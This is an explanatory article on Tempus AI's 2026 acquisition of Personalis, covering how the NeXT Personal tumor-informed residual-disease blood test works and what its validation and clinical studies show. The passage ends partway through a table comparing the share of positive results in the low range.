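# Tempus AI's acquisition of Personalis

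## What did Tempus buy, and what does a residual-disease test do?

On December 1, 2026, Tempus AI, a Chicago company that sequences tumors and sells AI and data services, completed its purchase of Personalis, a California company that makes a blood test for traces of cancer left after treatment. The companies had signed the agreement on July 20. Tempus paid $16.25 a share, partly in cash and partly in its own stock, according to secwatch.observer's *Tempus closes $1.5B Personalis acquisition* (2026), an automated summary of the company's securities filing. Tempus announced the deal at $1.5 billion, excluding the Personalis shares it already owned. Personalis's shareholders had approved the merger by about ten to one the day before closing, according to secwatch.observer's *Personalis stockholders approve Tempus AI merger* (2026).

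### The two companies

Tempus makes most of its money from laboratory tests, though it calls itself a technology company. Its diagnostics business brought in $289.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 76% of the company's $382.5 million in revenue, according to *Q2 Earnings 2026* (2026), a letter to investors from Eric Lefkofsky, Tempus' founder, chief executive and board chair.

In Tempus' diagnostics business, a doctor sends in a piece of a patient's tumor or a tube of blood, and a Tempus laboratory sequences the DNA in it, which means reading the order of its letters. The doctor gets back a report on the tumor's mutations and the drugs that might suit them. Tempus also tests healthy people and patients for inherited cancer risk. On the day of the deal, Tempus told investors in its slides, *Acquisition of Personalis, Inc* (2026), that it ran about a million sequencing tests a year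 across four laboratories and that more than 55% of US cancer doctors were "connected to Tempus." These are the company's own figures, as of March 2026, and a connected doctor may not order tests often.

The remaining quarter of revenue comes from Tempus's Data & Applications business. The company combines the sequencing results with medical records, microscope images of tissue and other clinical data. Drug companies use such collections to look for biomarkers (measurable signs of who will respond to a drug) and to plan trials.

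Personalis's preliminary revenue for the same quarter was $22.4 million, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, or roughly a seventeenth of Tempus's. The company was based in Fremont, California, and had two kinds of customer. Doctors ordered NeXT Personal Dx, the residual-disease test at the center of the deal, and NeXT Dx, which profiles a tumor to help choose treatment. Drug companies bought sequencing from Personalis, which analyzed tumors to help them pick suitable patients for trials and supported biotech firms developing cancer therapies tailored to individual patients.

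Personalis's testing business was young and growing fast. The company delivered 10,384 clinical tests in the second quarter of 2026, a third more than in the previous quarter. That brought its total to just over 35,000, nearly three in ten of them delivered in that quarter alone. Both counts include NeXT Dx as well as the residual-disease test.

Most of that growth already came from sales by Tempus, which had sold the test alongside Personalis under a 2023 partnership. Lefkofsky told investors that Tempus had sold about 9,000 of Personalis's tests in the second quarter, MedTech Dive reported. If he and Personalis counted tests the same way, that was well over four fifths of the total. Tempus could therefore already offer the test to its customers without the acquisition. The purchase gave it the laboratory operation, the work for drug companies, more than 70 patents and all of the revenue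 from each test instead of a partner's share.

### A patient with clear scans

For example, a 64-year-old woman has lung cancer that was found early. Her surgeon removes the part of the lung that holds the tumor. The pathologist sees no cancer at the cut edges, and a scan some weeks later shows none either.

She may be cured, or some cells may have left the tumor before the operation and settled in her liver or bones. A scan can't rule that out, because a lump has to grow to a few millimeters before it shows up, and by then it contains millions of cells. Cancer that remains after treatment in amounts too small for scans to show is called residual disease, or MRD. The M stands for "molecular" in some documents, including the slides Tempus showed investors, and "minimal" in others, such as Fierce Biotech's report on the deal. The two terms mean the same thing here.

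Her doctor can offer further drugs, chemotherapy or immunotherapy, over several months. If cancer cells remain, this may be the best time to attack them, while there are few. If none remain, she will go through the side effects, some of which can be permanent, and gain nothing. Doctors usually decide based on the cancer's stage, meaning how large the tumor was and whether it had reached the lymph nodes. Stage gives the odds for a group. Suppose that of 1,000 patients like her, 300 (an invented number) will relapse without more treatment. Treating everyone would then mean giving 700 people drugs they don't need. A residual-disease test is an attempt to find out whether she is one of the 300.

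### Tumor DNA in the blood

When cells die, they release short fragments of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the bloodstream. Everyone has it, and most of it comes from ordinary blood cells. The body clears the fragments within hours, so a blood sample gives a fairly current picture of which cells are dying. In a person with cancer, some of the fragments may come from the tumor and carry its mutations. These are called circulating tumor DNA, or ctDNA. After a successful operation, the ctDNA should disappear. If it is still there weeks later, or comes back, tumor cells in the body are probably shedding it.

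Residual disease is hard to detect because a few surviving cancer cells leave almost no tumor DNA in the blood, and it is mixed with far more normal DNA. A patient with widespread cancer can have much more tumor DNA. Laboratories measure these low levels in parts per million (ppm), the number of tumor fragments in every million fragments of cell-free DNA. Tempus says NeXT Personal can detect levels as low as 1.67 ppm, or about one tumor fragment in 600,000.

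Tests look for them in two ways. For a tumor-informed test, the laboratory sequences a sample of the patient's removed tumor, lists its mutations and builds a blood test for that one person. NeXT Personal, a test of this kind, tracks up to about 1,800 mutations. A tumor-naive test uses no tumor sample and looks for the same signs of cancer in every patient's blood.

A tumor-informed test takes time to build before it can give a first result, and it needs enough tumor tissue to sequence, which isn't always available. A tumor-naive test can start as soon as the blood arrives, but the laboratory doesn't know in advance which mutations the cancer has, so a very faint signal is harder to tell from background noise. Tempus already had a tumor-naive test, xM, and the purchase adds a tumor-informed one. On the day of the announcement, Lefkofsky said test volumes had "shifted pretty dramatically"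 towards tumor-informed tests over the last several quarters, but that Tempus would keep investing in the tumor-naive kind.

### Sensitivity, specificity and what a negative result is worth

Sensitivity and specificity measure a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

If the 1,000 patients, 300 of whom still have cancer, take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, it will find 240 of the 300 cancers and miss 60. It will also wrongly flag seven of the 700 patients who are free of cancer and clear the other 693. A patient who tests positive then has a 97% chance of having cancer (240 out of 247), and one who tests negative has a 92% chance of being free of it (693 out of 753). The second figure, the negative predictive value, matters most for the woman deciding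 whether to skip chemotherapy. Before the test, her chance of being free of cancer was 70%.

Predictive values depend on who takes the test. If only 50 of the 1,000 had cancer left, the same test's negative predictive value would rise to about 99%, but a test that returned "negative" for everybody would reach 95% in that group. Positive results would be less reliable, since nearly one in five would be a false alarm.

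Researchers can't search a patient's whole body for stray cancer cells, so they check a residual-disease test by waiting to see which patients relapse. Sensitivity is then the share of relapsing patients who had tested positive beforehand, and it depends heavily on which results the researchers count. A single blood sample taken a month after surgery will catch fewer of these patients than a series of samples taken over three years, where any positive before the relapse counts as a success. A study can honestly report both figures for the same test and the same patients. Tempus advertised a sensitivity and a negative predictive value both above 99% in its July slides, but neither figure means much unless the reader knows which patients gave blood and when.

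Sensitivity in this sense is a percentage of patients, but the industry often uses the same word for the limit of 1.67 ppm, which is the lowest level of tumor DNA the laboratory method can detect in a sample. Some tumors, including certain early lung cancers, shed so little DNA that a sample may contain none even though the patient still has cancer. A lower limit ought to help when a sample contains very little tumor DNA, but it can't help when there is none.

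### Three uses

Doctors can use NeXT Personal, a residual-disease test, to find cancer that remains or has returned and to track how well a treatment works, according to Fierce Biotech.

**After surgery**, the woman with lung cancer faces a decision about further treatment. A positive result is a reason to start drugs or choose stronger ones. A negative result might be a reason to hold back on treatment, but that is harder to justify because the 60 missed patients in the example above all tested negative. Time is also short, because doctors want to begin any further treatment within weeks of the operation and a tumor-informed test has to be built first.

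**Watching for recurrence.** After treatment ends, a patient can give blood every few months for years, in the hope that the test will detect tumor DNA before a recurrence shows on a scan. Tempus says NeXT Personal detects recurrence 5 to 15 months earlier than scans do. Repeated testing gives the laboratory more chances to catch a relapse, but also more chances for error. If each test had a specificity of 99% and errors were independent, about 11 in 100 cancer-free patients would get at least one false alarm over twelve tests. This use also produces the most orders per patient, which matters a lot to a business that charges by the test.

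**Following response to drugs.** At this stage, doctor and patient usually know that cancer is present and want to know whether the treatment is working. NeXT Personal reports the amount of tumor DNA as well as whether it detected any, so a doctor can see whether the amount rises or falls between samples. That may be useful with immunotherapy, where a tumor sometimes looks larger on a scan because immune cells have moved into it. It can also be useful when a patient takes drugs to shrink a tumor before surgery.

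### Predicting relapse and preventing it

Suppose the woman skips the drugs, and in March a routine blood test comes back positive. No scan would have shown the relapse until November. The result raises two questions, and evidence on one is little help in answering the other.

Clinical validity is how well a test result predicts what happens to the patient. A residual-disease test has clinical validity if most patients who test positive relapse and most who test negative do not. Researchers can establish this by storing blood samples, following the patients and comparing the test results with who relapsed, without changing anyone's treatment.

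A test has clinical utility if acting on its result makes patients better off. Starting treatment in March rather than November might help her live longer. Or the drugs might work no better in March, and she would only have eight more months of knowing about the disease and perhaps eight more months of side effects. For a patient with a negative result, utility means that she can safely skip drugs she would otherwise have taken. The most convincing evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigns patients to treatment guided by the test or by the usual rules. Utility can differ between uses and between cancers because it depends on the drugs available as much as on the test.

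In its July slides, Tempus told investors that early detection and the treatment that follows "lead to significantly improved patient survival rates", which is a claim of utility. The results it listed for NeXT Personal itself are evidence of validity: earlier detection than imaging, accurate assessment of the risk of recurrence, and a link between an early fall in tumor DNA and longer survival on immunotherapy.

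## How does NeXT Personal find a few tumor fragments in a million?

NeXT Personal looks for many mutations at once. When tumor DNA is down to 3 ppm, any single mutation will almost never turn up in a blood sample, because the sample holds too little DNA. A laboratory that looks for 1,800 of the patient's mutations will probably find a few, which it then has to distinguish from sequencing mistakes. Northcott, Bartha and colleagues (2024) described the method and measured its performance in *Analytical validation of NeXT Personal®, an ultra-sensitive personalized circulating tumor DNA assay*. All of them worked at Personalis.

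### From the tumor to a personal panel

For the woman with lung cancer, testing starts with the tissue her surgeon removed, which the hospital preserves in formalin and paraffin wax. Her first test needs a piece of that tissue and blood collected in two kinds of tube, according to a Tempus order form (2025). One kind supplies blood cells as a sample of her normal DNA. The other keeps the cell-free DNA intact for the test itself. Later tests need only blood.

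A pathologist checks how much of the tissue is tumor, and the laboratory trims away normal parts where that helps. It then sequences the whole genome of both the tumor and the normal sample, reading each position about 30 times or more. Her tumor's DNA differs from a standard human genome in millions of places, but she inherited nearly all of those differences, and her blood cells have them too. Software removes the differences that both samples share, leaving a list of mutations that the tumor picked up as it grew.

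Sequencing the whole genome makes this list long. Many tumor-informed tests sequence only the exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, and track at most about 50 mutations. Most mutations lie outside the exome and have no effect on the cancer, but they distinguish its DNA from healthy DNA just as well.

The software then picks the best targets. It drops any mutation that appears in less than 10% of the tumor's DNA at that position. It also drops mutations in hard-to-read stretches of the genome and at places where inherited variants or blood-cell mutations often occur. It ranks the rest by how common they are in the tumor and by how seldom the laboratory's chemistry produces the same change by mistake. Common mutations are good targets because any surviving tumor cells probably carry them. The top 1,800 or so mutations become the patient's panel.

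Some tumors have too few good mutations to fill a panel. Northcott and colleagues built panels for 118 sets of patient samples, and nearly half reached the full size. About 70% had more than 1,000 targets and over 85% had more than 500.

### From the blood sample to a result

The laboratory orders a set of probes for the panel, short strands of DNA that stick to fragments from the chosen positions. Some weeks after the operation, the woman gives blood. The laboratory removes the cells, extracts the cell-free DNA from up to about 4 milliliters of the remaining plasma, and usually has about 15 nanograms (billionths of a gram) to work with. It copies the fragments, pulls out the ones that match her probes, and sequences those many times.

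Software groups the copies that came from the same original molecule and compares them. If one copy in a group shows a mutation and the others don't, the mutation is probably a copying or reading error, and the software discards it. Each group yields one "consensus" reading. After further noise suppression, the software counts the readings that carry one of her tumor's mutations and divides by all the readings at her panel's positions to get the result in ppm. A statistical test then determines whether the count is high enough to report as positive.

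### Why 1,800 mutations help

The number of tumor molecules the laboratory can expect to find is

G × f × V × r

where G is the number of genome copies in the sample, f is the tumor fraction, V is the number of mutations tracked and r is the share of molecules that the laboratory manages to recover and read. Here f means the share of molecules at a panel position that carry the tumor's mutation, which is also how NeXT Personal calculates ppm. Molecules land in a tube more or less at random, so the actual count varies around this average. The chance of finding at least one is

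1 − exp(−GfVr)

Ten nanograms of DNA contain about 3,000 copies of the genome. If the tumor fraction is 3 ppm, a sample of that size will have, on average, 0.009 mutated molecules at any one position, so more than 99% of samples will have none there. The table gives the chances for larger panels.

| Mutations tracked | Share recovered | Expected tumor molecules | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
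| 16 | 100% | 0.144 | 13% |
| 50 | 100% | 0.45 | 36% |
| 1,800 | 100% | 16.2 | nearly 100% |
| 1,800 | 20% | 3.24 | 96% |
| 500 | 20% | 0.9 | 59% |

Laboratories lose many molecules during processing, so full recovery is unrealistic, and the 20% here is only an illustration. Even with that loss, the large panel does far better than a small one with no losses. More blood would also help, since G and V have the same effect in the formula, but a laboratory tracking 16 mutations would need over 100 times as much blood to match one tracking 1,800.

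### Why errors set the limit

A real positive needs more than one molecule, because sequencing errors can look like tumor DNA. With full recovery, 3,000 genome copies and 1,800 positions give 5.4 million readings. Sequencing machines misread very roughly one letter in a thousand, which would produce thousands of errors, compared with 16 true tumor molecules. If the laboratory cuts the rate to one false signal per million readings, samples will still average about five false signals, and about one sample in 20 will have ten or more.

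NeXT Personal therefore compares the count with the expected number of errors. It calculates how often errors alone would produce a count at least that high in a sample with no tumor DNA. If that would happen less than once in 1,000 times, it reports a positive.

Under this rule, the error rate strongly affects how often the test detects a tumor. At 20% recovery, the laboratory gets 1.08 million readings. With one error per million, it can expect about one false signal and needs at least six mutated molecules for a positive. A patient at 3 ppm would reach six only about 27% of the time, even though 96% of such samples contain at least one real tumor molecule. If the laboratory cuts errors to one in ten million, three molecules are enough, and the chance of a correct positive rises to about 65%.

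Tracking more positions adds errors as well as signal, but it still helps because the signal grows in proportion to the number of positions, while the random variation in the errors grows only with the square root of that number.

Comparing copies can't remove every error. If a molecule is damaged before the laboratory copies it, all of its copies show the same false mutation. This is one reason to choose mutations that are unlikely to be confused with damage. Personalis calls its full set of methods NeXT SENSE and keeps the details of the grouping and filtering secret, so outsiders have to judge the methods by their results.

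### What the validation measured

To find the test's lower limit, Personalis scientists made samples with known amounts of tumor DNA. They grew breast cancer cells and normal cells from the same patient, collected the DNA that both released, and mixed the two in different proportions. They also tested blood from healthy donors. They reported four limits, which are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Level | What it means |
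|---|---|---|
| Limit of blank | 0.72 ppm | 95% of samples without tumor DNA read no higher than this |
| Detection threshold | 1.67 ppm | A reading above this counts as positive |
| Limit of detection | 3.45 ppm | 95% of samples with this much tumor DNA test positive |
| Limit of quantification | 10 ppm | The lowest level at which the total error stayed under 25% |

The 1.67 ppm that Tempus advertises is the detection threshold. Readings vary slightly above and below the true value, so a sample containing 1.67 ppm should test positive only about half the time. The limit of detection, 3.45 ppm, is a better guide to what the test finds reliably. It comes from 70 runs on samples between 0.8 and 8.2 ppm. The scientists used two batches of reagents, which gave limits of 1.80 and 3.45 ppm, and reported the higher one.

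These figures also come from a single panel, the one for the breast cancer cells. Among the panels for the 118 sets of patient samples, thresholds ranged from 1.0 to 12 ppm, with a median of 2.0. So the test can be about seven times less sensitive than the advertised figure for some patients, and slightly more sensitive for others. Personalis's product page advertises detection "down to ~1" ppm, which is the best case in that range.

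The limit of quantification matters to doctors tracking a patient's response to drugs. Above 10 ppm, Northcott and colleagues treat a difference of more than 25% between two samples as real. Below 10 ppm, a change such as 4 to 6 ppm may be due to chance.

The paper also reports a sensitivity of 100%, but that figure is based on 40 samples containing either 50 or 500 ppm. These were the lowest concentrations the scientists could buy ready-made, and even 50 ppm is over 14 times the limit of detection. Any good test of this kind should detect both concentrations, so the other measurements are more informative.

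To measure specificity, the scientists tested blood from 118 healthy donors, using for each sample a panel built for a different, unrelated cancer patient. None tested positive. With only 118 samples, though, the true specificity could be as low as 96.8%, below the company's target of 99.9%. The scientists therefore reused the sequencing data to simulate 23,600 more panels in two ways. One method produced four false positives and the other produced 31.

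The paper gives the second result as a specificity of 99.95%, but 31 false positives out of 23,600 is 99.87%, just under the target. *Correction* (Northcott, Bartha and colleagues, 2024) later fixed a different misprint but did not change this figure. With either figure, the simulations suggest roughly one false positive in 1,000 tests or fewer. At 99.9% specificity, if errors were independent, about one cancer-free patient in 100 would get a false positive over twelve tests.

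Finally, the scientists ran the whole process on 118 sets of samples from patients with nine types of cancer, most of them at stage II or III. They excluded five sets because the blood and the tumor evidently came from different people, which they attributed to mistakes by the suppliers. Of the remaining 113, one failed because of contamination, a success rate of 99.1%. However, every tumor sample was at least 20% tumor and yielded enough DNA, and hospitals will sometimes send worse material.

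No regulator has approved these figures. Personalis runs NeXT Personal Dx as a laboratory-developed test, meaning it designs the test and performs it in its own laboratory. US rules require the laboratory to establish the test's accuracy and precision, but the Food and Drug Administration has not cleared or approved the test.

### Where the method breaks down

The laboratory needs only about one cubic millimeter of tumor tissue to build a panel, according to *NeXT Personal*, a Personalis paper for drug companies. But *ctDNA-based detection of residual disease*, a 2026 review of testing in lung cancer, notes that some tumors are hard to reach with a needle and that drugs given before surgery leave some patients with no living tumor to remove. An earlier biopsy may help if the hospital kept enough of it.

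Tumors with few mutations are harder to track because V is smaller. *Bridging horizons beyond CIRCULATE-Japan*, a 2024 review, describes the same effect in another whole-genome test, which can detect lower levels of tumor DNA in cancers with many mutations.

A bigger problem is a tumor that releases very little DNA. If the woman's remaining cancer produces only 0.1 ppm, the same 10 nanograms and 1,800 mutations at 20% recovery give 0.108 expected molecules. About nine samples in ten would then contain no readable tumor molecule. More blood would help somewhat, and so would another test a few months later if the cancer had grown. The amount of cell-free DNA also varies between patients. Plasma samples in the validation study yielded from 3.4 to 420 nanograms, though the laboratory never put more than 30 into the test.

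Building the personal test takes about four to five weeks, according to Personalis' *patient brochure early stage lung cancer*, and later results take 10 to 15 days from the arrival of each blood sample. The laboratory can build the panel while the woman recovers from her operation if the hospital sends her tissue straight afterward. If the hospital waits until she comes back to discuss chemotherapy, the result may arrive too late to help with that decision. *Ultrasensitive ctDNA detection for preoperative disease stratification in early-stage lung adenocarcinoma*, a 2025 study that used NeXT Personal, lists complexity, cost and turnaround time as drawbacks of tumor-informed tests in general.

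Blood cells can cause false positives. As people age, some of the cells that make blood acquire mutations and multiply, a condition known as clonal hematopoiesis. Since most cell-free DNA comes from blood cells, these mutations can show up in the plasma of someone who has no cancer left. NeXT Personal protects well against this by comparing the tumor with the patient's own blood cells and avoiding positions where such mutations are common. Some could still end up in a patient's panel, and the specificity study couldn't have caught them. It tested healthy donors with other people's panels, and a donor would hardly ever share a stranger's blood-cell mutations. Such a false positive could also recur at every blood draw, so repeating the test wouldn't expose it.

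The panel is also fixed, so it can't include mutations that the cancer acquires later, such as those that make it resistant to a drug. The test should usually still find the cancer, because the surviving cells keep most of their old mutations, but the doctor won't learn about the new ones. In early 2026 Personalis added Real-Time Variant Tracker, which reports resistance mutations and mutations that a drug can target, according to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). The test would probably miss a new, unrelated cancer, which would share almost none of the panel's mutations.

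### Tempus's own test, xM

Tempus launched both tests for doctors in May 2024 under its xM brand, so the names are confusing. "xM" alone is Tempus's tumor-naive test, which is for colorectal cancer only. "xM (NeXT Personal Dx)" is the Personalis test, which works with solid tumors in general.

xM looks for signs of colorectal cancer in two ways, as Tempus (2024) explains in an overview for researchers. One part of the test reads methylation, the small chemical tags that cells attach to their DNA to help control which genes are active. Colorectal tumors tend to have tags in places where healthy tissue doesn't, and the reverse. Tempus sequenced DNA from people with colorectal cancer and from presumably healthy people, and used machine learning to train software to tell the two patterns apart. The other part looks for common cancer mutations in more than 100 genes. If either part finds enough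 evidence, the result is positive.

Accepting a signal from either part helps xM catch more cancers, but it also raises the risk of a false positive, because an error in either part can cause one. A particular risk is that the part that looks for mutations will mistake those from blood cells for tumor mutations, because xM has no tumor sample to compare them with. Tempus uses software to filter out blood-cell mutations and inherited variants.

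The advantage of xM is speed, with Tempus promising "rapid results from one blood draw". For comparison, Tempus's general blood test for tumor mutations, which also needs no tissue, takes about seven to nine days, according to a Tempus guide for clinics (2026). A colorectal cancer patient could therefore have an xM result before a laboratory had finished building her NeXT Personal panel.

xM misses more cancers, though. In a study of Japanese patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer, it found tumor DNA four weeks after surgery in 22 of the 36 who later relapsed, or 61%. It also gave a positive result for four of the 33 who did not relapse, a specificity of 88%. For NeXT Personal, Tempus cites preliminary results from another colorectal study, in which the test detected 87% of relapsing patients two to eight weeks after surgery. Different patients took part and the sampling windows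 differed, so the true gap between the two tests could be smaller or larger than these figures suggest.

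## What have the clinical studies shown, and does acting on the result help patients?

People with a positive NeXT Personal result after cancer surgery relapse far more often than people with a negative one. Researchers have found this in lung, breast and colorectal cancer, which is good evidence of clinical validity, though most of the studies included few relapses. Clinical utility, meaning whether acting on the result helps patients, is less certain. The main randomized trials in which doctors chose treatment based on a ctDNA result used other tests. One of them, in bladder cancer, showed longer survival, while the trials in colon cancer gave mixed results.

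Many of these studies report a hazard ratio, which compares how fast relapses or deaths occur in two groups. A hazard ratio of 5 means patients in one group relapse at five times the rate of those in the other. The 95% confidence interval, given here in parentheses, is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and it can be very wide in small studies.

### Lung cancer before surgery

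Much of the lung evidence comes from TRACERx, a British research program that follows people with early non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind. *Ultrasensitive ctDNA detection for preoperative disease stratification in early-stage lung adenocarcinoma* reports results for 171 of these patients, who had stage I to III disease, using only blood drawn before surgery.

NeXT Personal found tumor DNA in 76 of the 94 patients with adenocarcinoma (81%), a subtype that often sheds little DNA, and in all 77 patients with other subtypes. Stage I adenocarcinoma was the hardest to detect. The test found it in 16 of 28 patients (57%, though the paper's abstract gives 53%). An older test in the same program, which tracked about 200 mutations per patient, had found only 14% of stage I adenocarcinomas.

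Among patients with adenocarcinoma, five-year survival was 100% in the 18 who tested negative, 61% in those with low levels of tumor DNA and 49% in those with high levels. Compared with negative patients, the hazard ratio for death was 11.1 (1.5 to 83) at low levels and 19.3 (2.6 to 146) at high levels. The intervals are wide because the negative group was small and had almost no deaths. In the other subtypes, every patient tested positive, so a positive result could not distinguish between patients, and a high level was not clearly linked to relapse (hazard ratio 1.8, 0.93 to 3.9).

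The plasma had been frozen for two to nine years, but the tumor tissue was a bigger problem. The researchers had preserved tumor samples from 204 patients, but 64 of the samples produced a weak panel or none, probably because the tissue was old. The researchers were able to use frozen tissue instead for 31 of these patients and left the other 33 out of the analysis. Personalis staff ran the tests and co-wrote the paper, though they didn't know the patients' outcomes during testing.

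If the woman with lung cancer had been tested before her operation, the result might have helped her doctor estimate how dangerous the tumor was, but it couldn't have shown whether the surgeon would remove all of it. *Clinical Frontiers and Applications Progress of ctDNA in Precision Treatment*, a Chinese review from July 2026, found no evidence that doctors can safely cut back surgery or the usual drugs because of a negative result before the operation.

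### Lung cancer after surgery

A larger study from the same program bears most directly on her decision. *Longitudinal ultrasensitive ctDNA monitoring for high-resolution lung cancer risk prediction* (Black, Karasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 2,994 plasma samples from 431 patients, taken before surgery, afterward and through years of follow-up.

The researchers defined a window from 10 to 120 days after surgery. James Black, the first author, told Busch (2026), in *The faintest signal in blood can reveal whether lung cancer is returning*, that they left out the first days because samples taken two days after surgery gave false positives, probably from DNA that the removed tumor had shed. Within the window, 29% of patients tested positive. The test caught 62% of those who later relapsed, with a specificity of 93%.

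Based on these three figures, about 40% of the patients relapsed. Among 1,000 such patients, the test would detect about 250 of the roughly 400 who relapsed and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag about 40 of the 600 who stayed well. A patient who tested positive would have about an 86% chance of relapse. One who tested negative would have about a 21% chance, which is a high risk for someone hoping to skip chemotherapy. The negative predictive value is therefore about 79%, far below the figure above 99% in Tempus's July slides.

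Some of those 40 apparent false alarms may have been correct, because chemotherapy after surgery was part of standard care in this group and may have cured some people who still had cancer.

Repeated testing finds more relapses, but it could still miss those confined to the chest or the brain, which often shed very little DNA. Over the whole follow-up, the test detected tumor DNA a median of 158 days before doctors documented the relapse, with a range from 0 to 1,732 days.

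Patients with low but detectable levels of tumor DNA after surgery did worse than those who tested negative and better than those with high levels. In a later analysis of the same 431 patients, even a level below 10 ppm was associated with about three times the risk of recurrence, according to Clinical Lab Products' *Personalis MRD Test Detects Early Cancer Recurrence* (2026), which draws on a company release.

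Patients whose tumor DNA persisted through chemotherapy were more than five times as likely to relapse as those whose tumor DNA disappeared, according to Personalis' *New Publication Demonstrates the Importance of NeXT Personal Ultrasensitive Detection*. Black told Busch that clearance was "almost like a biological receipt" for treatment that works. That is plausible, and in an exploratory analysis only patients who completed standard chemotherapy cleared their tumor DNA. But the patients weren't randomly assigned to chemotherapy, and those fit enough to finish it may have had better prospects anyway.

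Many people with early lung cancer also now receive immunotherapy, which few did when these patients had their operations. The study's listed funders are a London hospital trust, the Francis Crick Institute, a Novo Nordisk research foundation and the European Research Council. Several Personalis scientists are among the authors.

### Early breast cancer

*Whole genome sequencing-powered ctDNA sequencing for breast cancer detection* (Garcia-Murillas, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) reports on 78 women and men with early breast cancer, most of whom had drug treatment before surgery. The British team tested 617 of their plasma samples, taken at diagnosis, during drug treatment, after surgery, every three months in the first year and every six months after that.

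The team had presented the main results a year earlier. In the slides, *Ultra-sensitive ctDNA mutation tracking to identify molecular residual disease and predict relapse*, Garcia-Murillas, Cutts and colleagues (2024) reported tumor DNA in 49 of the 50 patients who had given blood at diagnosis. Over a median follow-up of more than six years, the test turned positive a median of 15 months before relapse, and 41 months before in the longest case. That median and the roughly five months found in lung cancer match the range of 5 to 15 months that Tempus advertises.

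The slides also report 100% for sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values. But the sensitivity figure is based on only 11 patients who relapsed, so the true sensitivity could be as low as about 72%. The 11 exclude another four patients who relapsed but had given no blood after surgery.

The specificity figure doesn't count as false positives three patients who tested positive after surgery, then tested negative at every later visit and never relapsed. Counting them lowers specificity to 95% (60 of 63), and lowers the chance that a patient who ever tests positive will relapse to 79% (11 of 14). The researchers wrote that they don't understand the biology of these cases. The patients may have had a small amount of cancer that later drugs or their immune systems destroyed. The lower figures are the ones that apply when a doctor is deciding whether to start treatment after a single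 positive test.

The hazard ratios on the slides are modest. For each step up in the logarithm of the tumor DNA level at diagnosis, the hazard ratio was 1.8 for relapse (0.99 to 3.4) and 2.2 for death (1.03 to 4.7). Researchers at the Institute of Cancer Research and the Royal Marsden Hospital in London did the work with co-authors from Personalis.

### An American breast cancer study that missed its main goal

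PREDICT-DNA may be the most informative study of NeXT Personal, even though it failed to meet its goal. It enrolled 227 patients at 24 US sites between 2016 and 2018. All had stage II or III breast cancer of an aggressive kind, either HER2-positive or triple-negative, and were due to receive drugs before surgery. In *The Pathologic Response Evaluation and Detection in Circulating Tumor-DNA Study*, Hunter, Parsons and colleagues (2026) tested whether a negative blood test after the drugs meant that no cancer was left in the breast and lymph nodes. If it did at least 90% of the time, later studies could test whether some patients might skip the operation.

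A negative test did not reliably rule out remaining cancer. Of 100 patients who tested negative, 40 still had cancer at surgery, a negative predictive value of 60% (50% to 69%). The paper's abstract misreports this result, giving 40% as the share of patients with remaining cancer who tested negative. According to the numbers in the full text, 69 of the tested patients had remaining cancer that a pathologist could see under a microscope, and the test missed 40 of them, or 58%.

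Yet the test predicted relapse well, a secondary goal set in advance for triple-negative disease. After three years, 95% of patients who tested negative before surgery were free of invasive disease, compared with 57% of those who tested positive (hazard ratio 8.9, 2.4 to 33). Half of the triple-negative patients with cancer left at surgery had tested negative, and they did about as well as those with no cancer left, presumably because the operation removed what remained. A blood test may detect cancer that has spread or can spread more readily than a small remnant in the breast.

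The difference was larger after surgery. The researchers used each patient's last blood sample from the first year and had follow-up for 151 people. Fifteen tested positive, and all 13 of those with at least three years of follow-up relapsed. Of the 136 who tested negative, four relapsed within five years. In triple-negative patients the hazard ratio was 128, with an interval from 15 to 1,083, so a positive result clearly meant a much higher risk, but how much higher is uncertain. Across both kinds of cancer, a positive result preceded 13 of the 17 known relapses, or 76%.

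The median warning time was 7.9 months in triple-negative disease and 5.9 months in HER2-positive disease, about half what the British team found. Patients in PREDICT-DNA gave blood less often, at six months and then once a year, and the warning time depends on the blood-draw schedule as well as the test's chemistry.

Researchers in the study obtained tumor tissue from 216 patients, mostly small needle samples, and ended up with panels for 183 (85%). This gives a more realistic idea of how often the laboratory can build a panel than the company's validation work does. Most of the patients didn't receive the immunotherapy that is now standard for triple-negative disease, so the study's relapse rates may not apply to patients treated today.

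Susan G. Komen, the Breast Cancer Research Foundation and others paid for the study, according to The ASCO Post's *Breast Cancer*, and four of the authors worked at Personalis. In its press release on the paper, Personalis highlighted the results on relapse and did not mention that the study had missed its primary goal.

### Colorectal and other cancers

VICTORI, a study led by the University of British Columbia, follows more than 100 people with operable colorectal cancer at stages I to IV. In a 2026 interim analysis, NeXT Personal had detected tumor DNA four weeks after surgery in 82% of the patients who later relapsed. With repeated testing, it detected every relapse before a scan did. These figures come from a company release that Clinical Lab Products summarized. The release doesn't give the number of relapses, so 82% could mean 9 of 11 patients or 82 of 100.

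Signatera, a rival test made by the Texas company Natera, has far more data in colorectal cancer. It is also tumor-informed, and its standard version tracks 16 mutations. The Japanese study GALAXY used Signatera in more than 2,000 people with colorectal cancer, and 78% of those who tested positive had a recurrence, according to the 2025 review *Integrating Circulating Tumor DNA into Clinical Management of Colorectal Cancer*.

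Results for NeXT Personal in other cancers are early and come mostly from conference presentations. In 98 people with melanoma, for example, the test detected recurrences a median of 212 days before imaging did. In 72 people with ovarian cancer, a positive result after chemotherapy and surgery was associated with 3.5 times the risk of disease progression.

### Response to immunotherapy

Researchers have also used the test to follow people receiving immunotherapy for advanced cancer. In December 2025, Personalis announced one such study from the Vall d'Hebron Institute of Oncology in Barcelona, and in February 2026 it announced another that covered a range of advanced cancers.

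A third study, DARWIN 2, looked at people with lung cancer that had spread. Personalis (2026) reported that every patient whose tumor DNA disappeared and stayed away was free of progression three years later, and that patients who never cleared it were five times as likely to get worse. This kind of comparison makes the test look better than it is, because a patient's tumor DNA has to stay undetectable for some time before the response counts as durable, and a patient whose cancer grows back in the meantime can't join that group. A fairer comparison would sort patients by their result on a fixed date early in treatment and count progression only from that date.

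None of this establishes whether switching drugs after a bad result helps, which depends on whether a better drug is available.

### How much the extra sensitivity adds

Personalis's case for its test rests on results below 100 ppm, which it calls the ultrasensitive range. The share of positive results in that range is large in every study:

| Study | Positive results counted | Share in the low range |
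|---|---|---|
| TRACERx, lung adenocarcinoma | Before surgery | 42% (below 80 ppm) |
| British breast study | All samples | 39% |
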